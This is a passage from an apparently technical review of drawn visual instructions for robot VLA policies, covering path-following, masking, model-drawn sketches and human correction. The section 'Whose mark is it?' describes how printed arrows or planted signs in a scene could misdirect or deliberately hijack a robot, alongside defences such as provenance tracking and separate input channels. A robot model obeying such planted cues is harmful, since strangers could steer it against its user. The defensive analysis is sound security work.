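This suggests that a mark should give the policy information it can't get from the words or the scene, as RT-Trajectory's drawings and Point-VLA's boxes do. *GuidedAttention* (2026) concludes that placing markers on the input image is not enough for a policy to use them reliably, which is in line with the results for VP-VLA. GuidedAttention's method uses user-chosen points to direct the policy's internal attention.

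Hiding the scene in some training images, as with GT-VLA, also makes a policy rely on the drawn path. Zhong and colleagues sorted GT-VLA's failed trials by cause and found that failure to follow the path accounted for only 0.6 to 8.3 percent of them, depending on the test. A version of the policy that received the correct target but no path repeated memorised movements. A current policy can therefore learn to follow a line fairly reliably, but the general-purpose VLAs in LIBERO-VIFO have shown little evidence of doing so.

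### How closely does the robot follow?

The failure count for GT-VLA doesn't measure how far the gripper strayed from the line, and it leaves out successful trials in which the robot took another route. Most tests of drawn instructions have this limitation because they record only whether the robot finished the task, so a robot that carries a cup to the right shelf by the wrong route scores the same as one that follows the line.

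There are several ways to measure adherence more directly:

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Whether the final state is right | The route, and tasks the scene gives away |
| Target touched | Whether the robot chose the right object | The route and what happens afterwards |
| Direction of movement | Whether the robot responded to a correction | The exact path |
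| Distance from the line | How closely the robot followed the route | Whether it completed the task |

Fang, Feng and colleagues used the second measure, which they call the grounding rate. With new instructions, π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8 percent of trials but completed the task in 13.2 percent, so the completion rate alone would have missed many partly correct responses. In a conflict test, the grounding rate could reveal when a robot starts towards the marked object but never finishes the marked task.

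Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, studied written instructions about how to do a task, but their method would also suit drawings. After a robot failed, they had it try again with a written correction, with the reverse of that correction, or with no correction but a new random seed. Three general VLAs succeeded in 12.8 percent of these attempts with the right correction, 11.8 percent with the reversed one, and 28.2 percent with only a new seed.

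Training with descriptions of each stage of the movement raised the share of trials in which robots moved in the direction of the correction from about 53 percent, where chance is 50, to about 84 percent. This did not consistently raise task success, so measuring only success would have missed the improvement.

Park and colleagues also designed tasks that a robot can complete only by following the instruction. In one, it must take a specified path around a transparent barrier. None of the models they tested did this reliably. If the instruction were a drawn path instead of a sentence, such a task would show whether the robot had followed the line, because the shortest route would fail.

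Following a line also requires telling it apart from its neighbours. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked VLMs to list the coloured dots along a wire that crossed no other wire. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got the whole sequence right 76.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 got it right 51.8 percent of the time. In 40 to 54 percent of the errors, the model started on the right wire and then jumped to a nearby one.

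On a single spiral, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7 to 20.3 percent as the turns got closer together, while people's fell only from 100 to 98.6 percent. These models were answering questions, not steering robots, and their developers have since released stronger ones. But many VLAs are built on VLMs, and Hong and colleagues found that information about where the line continued was already weakening in the part of the model that processes the image. A user who draws a path that doubles back would be wise to leave space between the two stretches.

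### Cues as objects and hazardous tasks

A cue can also be a physical object in the scene, such as a note on the table. Qian and colleagues placed text cards, signs and codes in the simulator as objects. Accuracy on the questions was on average 17.7 percentage points lower than with the same kinds of cue drawn on the image. Success was 29.0 points lower in the permitted test and 35.4 points lower in the no-language test.

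They suggest that the arm may hide or move a card, and that the card looks different from different camera angles. An extra object on the table may also make the scene less familiar, which would matter if the robot had been relying on the scene. Testing with a blank card would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the card's presence alone.

On a real arm, π0.5 stacked cups when told to follow a note that specified cup stacking. When told to stack the cups with a note showing "STOP", the robot kept stacking. Qian and colleagues consider this consistent with their simulated results. But the robot stacked cups in both cases, so the demonstration doesn't show that it read either note.

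MolmoAct2 was also tested in six simulated scenes that each offered a safe task and a hazardous one, with hazards such as fire and electric shock. When told to follow a cue for the hazardous task, the robot completed that task in 13.3 percent of attempts. When the instruction named the safe task instead, the robot never completed the hazardous task, but it completed the safe one in only 46.2 percent of attempts.

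The 13.3 percent may reflect difficult tasks, so it should not be taken as a sign of caution. MolmoAct2 completed 95.4 percent of the tasks specified by the sentence in the main conflict test, so these scenes were evidently harder for it. Its success rate with hazardous cues was 29 percent of its rate with safe sentences. This is close to the main benchmark, where its rate with cues was 34 percent of its rate with sentences.

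### Whose mark is it?

Suppose a user draws an arrow from a cup to a shelf, and the camera also shows a delivery box with a printed arrow pointing to the floor. Once software paints the user's arrow onto the image, both arrows are coloured pixels, and the policy has no reliable way to tell which one the user drew. The printed arrow could misdirect the robot by accident, and someone could also put up a sign to redirect it deliberately.

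Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that some signs should override the user, such as one that forbids entry to a dangerous area. A robot that ignores all signs will miss such warnings, but if it obeys them all, strangers can control it. The test with the "STOP" note is therefore ambiguous, because Qian and colleagues count the note as unauthorised, but in a workshop it might be a warning that the robot should heed.

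Chang and colleagues propose using separate models to perceive the scene and decide what to do, and checking the reliability of visual instructions between the two steps. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends recording where each piece of information came from, how recent it is and which actions it may influence. Under such a scheme, a user's arrow could assign a task, while a sign in the room could make the robot stop or keep away but not give it a new task.

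For a drawing made on a screen, the source is easy to record, because the software receives the user's strokes separately from the camera image. The information disappears only when the software combines the two. Some systems keep them apart:

- RT-Trajectory puts the drawing in extra image channels, and Jang and colleagues do the same with the arrows in AxisGuide.
- *DeicticVLA* compares marks painted on the image with masks that enter through a separate channel. An empty mask leaves the policy's visual input unchanged.
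- Chen and colleagues write the path's pixel coordinates into the text command, so nothing appears on the image.

These designs mainly aim to help the policy see the scene and the instruction clearly, but they also give the user's drawing a channel that a sign in the room can't directly add marks to. A printed arrow would still appear in the camera image, and the policy could react to it. To learn to ignore it, the policy would probably need training scenes with stray arrows that the demonstrator disregarded. A test could then show one arrow in the user's channel and a conflicting one on a box, and measure which one the robot follows.

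## What changes when a model draws the instruction?

In many systems from 2025 and 2026, a person gives an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", a VLM draws a path or marks on the camera image, and a second model moves the arm according to the drawing. VP-VLA works this way, using crosshairs and boxes as the marks. *RoboInter* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) calls the general pattern "plan-then-execute". A single model can also do both steps, as in MolmoAct, which plans a path before it acts.

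### Paths from videos and code

In 2023, Gu and colleagues tested RT-Trajectory with machine-made drawings. When the paths came from videos of people picking up objects, the 2D version did far better than a conventional planner, and the 2.5D version succeeded in every trial.

A language model wrote code for some of the paths, using a description of the objects in the scene, the robot's constraints and the coordinate system. The code produced a series of gripper poses, which would normally go to a planner, but the researchers plotted them as a line instead. With these lines, RT-Trajectory was slightly better than the planner at picking up objects but worse at opening drawers.

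RT-Trajectory was trained on both opening drawers and picking up objects, so these results show that it can work with lines from other sources, but not that such lines help it with new skills.

Gu and colleagues also gave an image-generating model a camera image and a sentence and had it draw the path. This setup comes closest to the current arrangement. The lines were noisy, and the researchers give examples of the robot following them but no success rates.

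### Why split the work?

*HAMSTER* describes a VLM that takes one camera image and a sentence and outputs a list of points, each marked to show whether the gripper is open or closed. Software draws the points as a coloured line with circles, and a smaller policy follows the line.

One reason for this split is the supply of training data. A path on an image doesn't include the robot's commands, so the VLM can learn from simulations, recordings of other robots and, in principle, ordinary videos. HAMSTER's VLM trained on 320,000 simulated examples and 110,000 examples from real robots, as well as pointing tasks and general questions about images. None of this data came from the place where the researchers tested the robot, and the smaller policy needed only 320 demonstrations there.

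The researchers also tested whether an ordinary VLA could benefit from the simulated data by training OpenVLA on the same simulated tasks before the real demonstrations. It scored 0.54 on basic tasks, compared with 0.58 without the simulated data. They suggest that the simulated images and actions differed too much from the real ones. A line across an image transfers more easily because it doesn't depend on how a particular arm moves.

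Splitting the work also saves time. OpenVLA runs its whole network for every action, so it produces about six actions per second on a fast graphics card. HAMSTER runs its large VLM only once or a few times per attempt, while the small policy runs continuously. The small policy can also use depth measurements, which the VLM doesn't accept as input.

In tests on 74 real tasks, HAMSTER's average success rate was 20 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's. The paper describes this as a 50 percent relative gain, though elsewhere it says HAMSTER performed more than twice as well as OpenVLA. The same small policies without a drawn path did worse than OpenVLA, so the improvement can't come from the depth measurements alone.

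### Hiding the rest of the scene

A path shows the policy where to go, but the policy still has to ignore everything else on the table. *PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the VLM draw a path and choose which parts of the image stay visible. In the paper's terms, the VLM determines what to do and where to look, and the policy only has to learn how to move.

To make training examples, their software tracked a grid of points through 148,000 robot recordings and discarded every point that moved less than 5 percent of the image's size. The remaining points lay mostly on the arm and the objects it moved. While the robot works, the VLM predicts such points for the current scene. A small square around each one stays visible, and the rest of the image turns black.

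The researchers measured the contribution of each part on a simulated task with three coloured cubes, two of which the robot had to stack.

| What the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain image | 33.5% |
| Image with a path | 52.8% |
| Image with a mask | 65.6% |
| Image with both | 73.6% |

The mask helped more than the path, probably because it removed the third cube. A real arm guided by HAMSTER's path didn't earn even partial credit once the researchers added clutter to the table. Overall, PEEK succeeded about twice as often as HAMSTER. Zhang and colleagues also report a 41.4-fold improvement over the same policy without drawings, but this mainly reflects how rarely that policy succeeded. Its success rate without PEEK must have been at most 2.4 percent, since no success rate can exceed 100 percent.

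The rule for choosing visible points may cause the mask to hide obstacles from the policy. For example, a vase that the arm should avoid stays still in every good demonstration, so the rule treats it as irrelevant. If a user asks the robot to carry a cup past the vase, the mask may hide the vase.

### How well do VLMs draw paths?

*Point-It-Out* (2025) tests VLMs on three tasks: finding a named object, pointing to the right place to act (such as a drawer handle), and drawing a path for a robot arm. For the last task, the model receives an image, an instruction and the arm's starting position. People rate the path from 1 to 5.

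Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 4, and MolmoAct and OpenAI's o3 did fairly well. Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL were among the best at pointing but drew poor paths, so a model that can find the cup and the shelf can't necessarily draw a sensible route between them. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and several of their developers have since released stronger ones. The ratings don't show whether a robot could complete the task by following the path.

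HAMSTER and PEEK deal with this weakness by training the VLM on robot paths, but some error remains. On new images from a familiar dataset, PEEK's paths ended on average about 14 percent of the image's width from the recorded endpoint, though some tasks may have several reasonable endpoints.

The VLM does less in GT-VLA, where it only names the skills and gives a target point for each. A small trained network draws the path to that point and redraws it after every two groups of actions. Zhong and colleagues use a separate action network for each kind of skill because the path for picking up a cup can look the same as the path for putting one down, even though the gripper has to close for one and open for the other.

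To test how accurate the VLM has to be, the researchers moved each target point to a random spot within a set distance of the original, in images 224 pixels wide. GT-VLA still performed well at distances of up to 32 pixels, which usually left the point on or beside the right object. At 64 pixels, the point often landed on another object or on empty space, and success fell sharply.

The researchers also replaced the VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without retraining the rest of the system. Average success on unfamiliar simulated tasks fell from 43.8 percent to 37.5 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra, 37.0 percent with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 34.2 percent with Qwen 3.8 Max. AtomicVLA, which receives no outside guidance, reached 33.9 percent, so guidance from Qwen brought almost no overall advantage. The policy may have adapted to the way Gemini 3.1 Pro points, because that model also supplied the target points for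 training.

GT-VLA did better than π0.5 and AtomicVLA in all five sets of tests on a real arm that sorted toy vegetables onto plates and into baskets. Failures in these tests came most often from execution problems such as slipped grasps, and a minority came from mistakes by the VLM.

### One picture, two routes

Sometimes the instruction is clear but the camera image doesn't make the right route obvious. *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (Wu, Kumar and Berenson, 2026) studies a two-armed robot that has to lift a box out of a rack by its handles. If the right arm starts between the rack's posts, it has to go around a post to reach the handle, while from the other side it can go straight there. The two situations can look very similar to a policy, which then tends to reach straight for the handle in both.

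The researchers distinguish them with the linking number of two closed loops. One loop, L, runs through the robot and the box, with imaginary straight lines that join the grippers to the handles. The other, O, follows the relevant part of the rack. The number is

Lk(L, O) = (1/4π) ∮ ∮ (r − s)·(dr × ds) / ‖r − s‖³

where r runs along L and s runs along O. The result is 0 for two separate rings and 1 or −1 for two neighbouring links of a chain. Moving or bending the loops doesn't change it unless one loop passes through the other. In the box task, 0 means that the arm can go straight to the handle, and 1 means that it first has to go around the post.

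The exact calculation requires the positions and shapes of all the objects, which the robot doesn't have in the real world, so the researchers did it in a simulator. They moved the simulated gripper to random positions and calculated the number for each one. Where the number was wrong, a planner searched for a collision-free movement that corrected it. The researchers then projected the shortest such movement onto the camera image to get an arrow for training.

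A VLM learned from these examples to estimate the number from an image and then produce the points of an arrow. The robot carries out ten actions, and the VLM then repeats both steps with a new image. The table compares the resulting policy with PEEK and with a policy that received no drawings. The simulated tests used π0.5, and the real-world test used π0.

| Task | No drawing | PEEK | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
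| Thread a cable through a loop (simulation) | 47% | 20% | 77% |
| Lift a box out of a rack (simulation) | 45% | 66% | 82% |
| Pull a rope, no detour needed (simulation) | 52% | 50% | 64% |
| Lift a box out of a rack (real arms) | 20% | 3% | 60% |

Because of its labelling rule, PEEK's masks hid the loop in the cable task and the relevant posts in the box task. But the comparison also gave the arrows an unfair advantage. Wu and colleagues trained their policy on additional demonstrations of corrections, which the policy without drawings never received. For the real-world test, they also trained their own VLM on 1,000 labelled photographs but left PEEK's unchanged. A policy trained on the additional demonstrations but without arrows would show how much the arrows themselves contribute.

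The VLM estimated the number correctly for 92 percent of new simulated box scenes and about 75 percent of cable scenes. An attempt can still succeed after a wrong estimate. In some real trials, the arrow first pointed straight at the handle, but a later arrow led the arm around the post.

### Whose intention does the drawing show?

In the box task, the arrow adds a fact about the scene, so the user doesn't need to know it. A drawing can also convey information that the policy can't use when it is given in words. One of PEEK's test instructions was to give a banana to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. No celebrities appeared in the policy's training data, but the VLM could work out where the path should end.

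If the user's words leave a choice open, the VLM has to guess. In the earlier example of a table divided into 1,500 cells, "to the right of the plate" leaves about 300 cells for the cup. Suppose the VLM draws a mark that covers four of them. The mark is as precise as one drawn by hand, but

log₂(300/4) ≈ 6.2 bits

of that precision come from the model. If the user had one particular patch in mind and the model chose at random among 75 patches of that size, it would be right once in 75 attempts. A good VLM will do better by assuming that people usually want a cup near the plate, but it still has no access to this user's preference.

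The drawing also hides uncertainty, because the policy receives the same kind of line whether the sentence had one possible reading or several. A hand-drawn line that ends in an odd place may be deliberate, but a line from a VLM could end there because the model misinterpreted the instruction, placed the endpoint inaccurately or chose arbitrarily.

If the interface shows the model's drawing and waits before the arm moves, the user can see which cup the model chose and where the path ends.

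### Correcting the model's drawing

*Action-Sketcher* tests this kind of correction. The system is a single model, based on π0, that switches between planning and acting. When it plans, it writes the next step of the task and the coordinates of boxes, points and arrows, which software draws on the camera image. An arrow can show a movement between two points or a rotation about one of three axes. The model then produces movements until the step ends, something goes wrong or a person intervenes.

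The robot depends heavily on these sketches. Without them, success at stacking simulated blocks fell from 34.5 to 9.8 percent, and the share of steps completed when tidying a real table fell from 52 to 15 percent. Wrong sketches caused 61 percent of failed attempts.

In the experiment, a supervisor could pause the robot and make small changes to a sketch before the robot acted on it. The table shows the share of steps that the robot completed.

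| Task | Model's own sketches | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a table | 52.0% | 75.0% |
| Pour tea | 27.6% | 44.0% |
| Pick and place objects | 67.0% | 85.5% |

The paper describes the corrected performance as near perfect, but the robot still failed at more than half of the steps in pouring tea. Corrections eliminated 48 percent of the missed steps in tidying, 23 percent in pouring and 56 percent in picking and placing. Pouring may have improved least because, even with a correct sketch, the robot must still grip and tilt the teapot properly. The samples are small, with ten attempts each for tidying and pouring and 30 for picking and placing in the standard tests.

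The success rates don't show how much work the corrections took. People using the researchers' drawing tool to prepare training data finished about 2.3 steps per minute. Drawing all 16 steps of the tidying task at that rate would take about seven minutes. Correcting only the wrong sketches should be faster, but the supervisor has to look at every sketch to find them.

The researchers had chosen the tasks, so the supervisor knew the goal when correcting mistakes. A user at home could also change a sketch that fits the words of the instruction but not what they meant. MolmoAct's test with two bowls was closer to this situation, because the instruction was ambiguous and a person's line replaced the model's planned path. The arm moved towards the intended bowl in 14 of 15 trials.

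### Does the robot do what the drawing shows?

Checking a drawing is useful only if the robot follows it and keeps using it. The systems differ in how long they use each drawing.

| System | What the model draws | When it draws again |
|---|---|---|
| HAMSTER | Path with grasp and release points | Rarely or never during an attempt |
| PEEK | Path and mask | Every 25 to 32 time steps |
| Action-Sketcher | Boxes, points and arrows | At each new step of the task, or after a problem |
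| GT-VLA | Path to a target point | After every two groups of actions |
| Wu and colleagues' system | Arrow | After every ten actions |

A person could realistically approve each drawing from HAMSTER or Action-Sketcher. GT-VLA redraws its path too often for a person to approve each one, since computing a new path takes about 52 milliseconds and each group of actions about 74. But GT-VLA's target point normally stays the same for a whole skill, and the VLM takes about five seconds to choose it, so a person could approve the point instead.

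Direct evidence that the robot's movement matches the drawing is limited. Zhong and colleagues attributed at most 8.3 percent of GT-VLA's failed trials to a failure to follow the path, but they assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so the figure doesn't show whether the robot followed paths that were already inaccurate. In the real box task, Wu and colleagues' robot reached the correct side of the post in 83 percent of the trials that needed a correction, compared with 30 percent without drawings. The arrows probably influenced its route, although the additional training may have helped too.

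Designers don't always want the arm to follow the drawn path closely. Zhong and colleagues sometimes removed the path during training so that the policy would learn to cope with misleading paths. This makes the robot more reliable when the drawing is wrong, but a user who approves or corrects a path can't be sure the arm will follow it.
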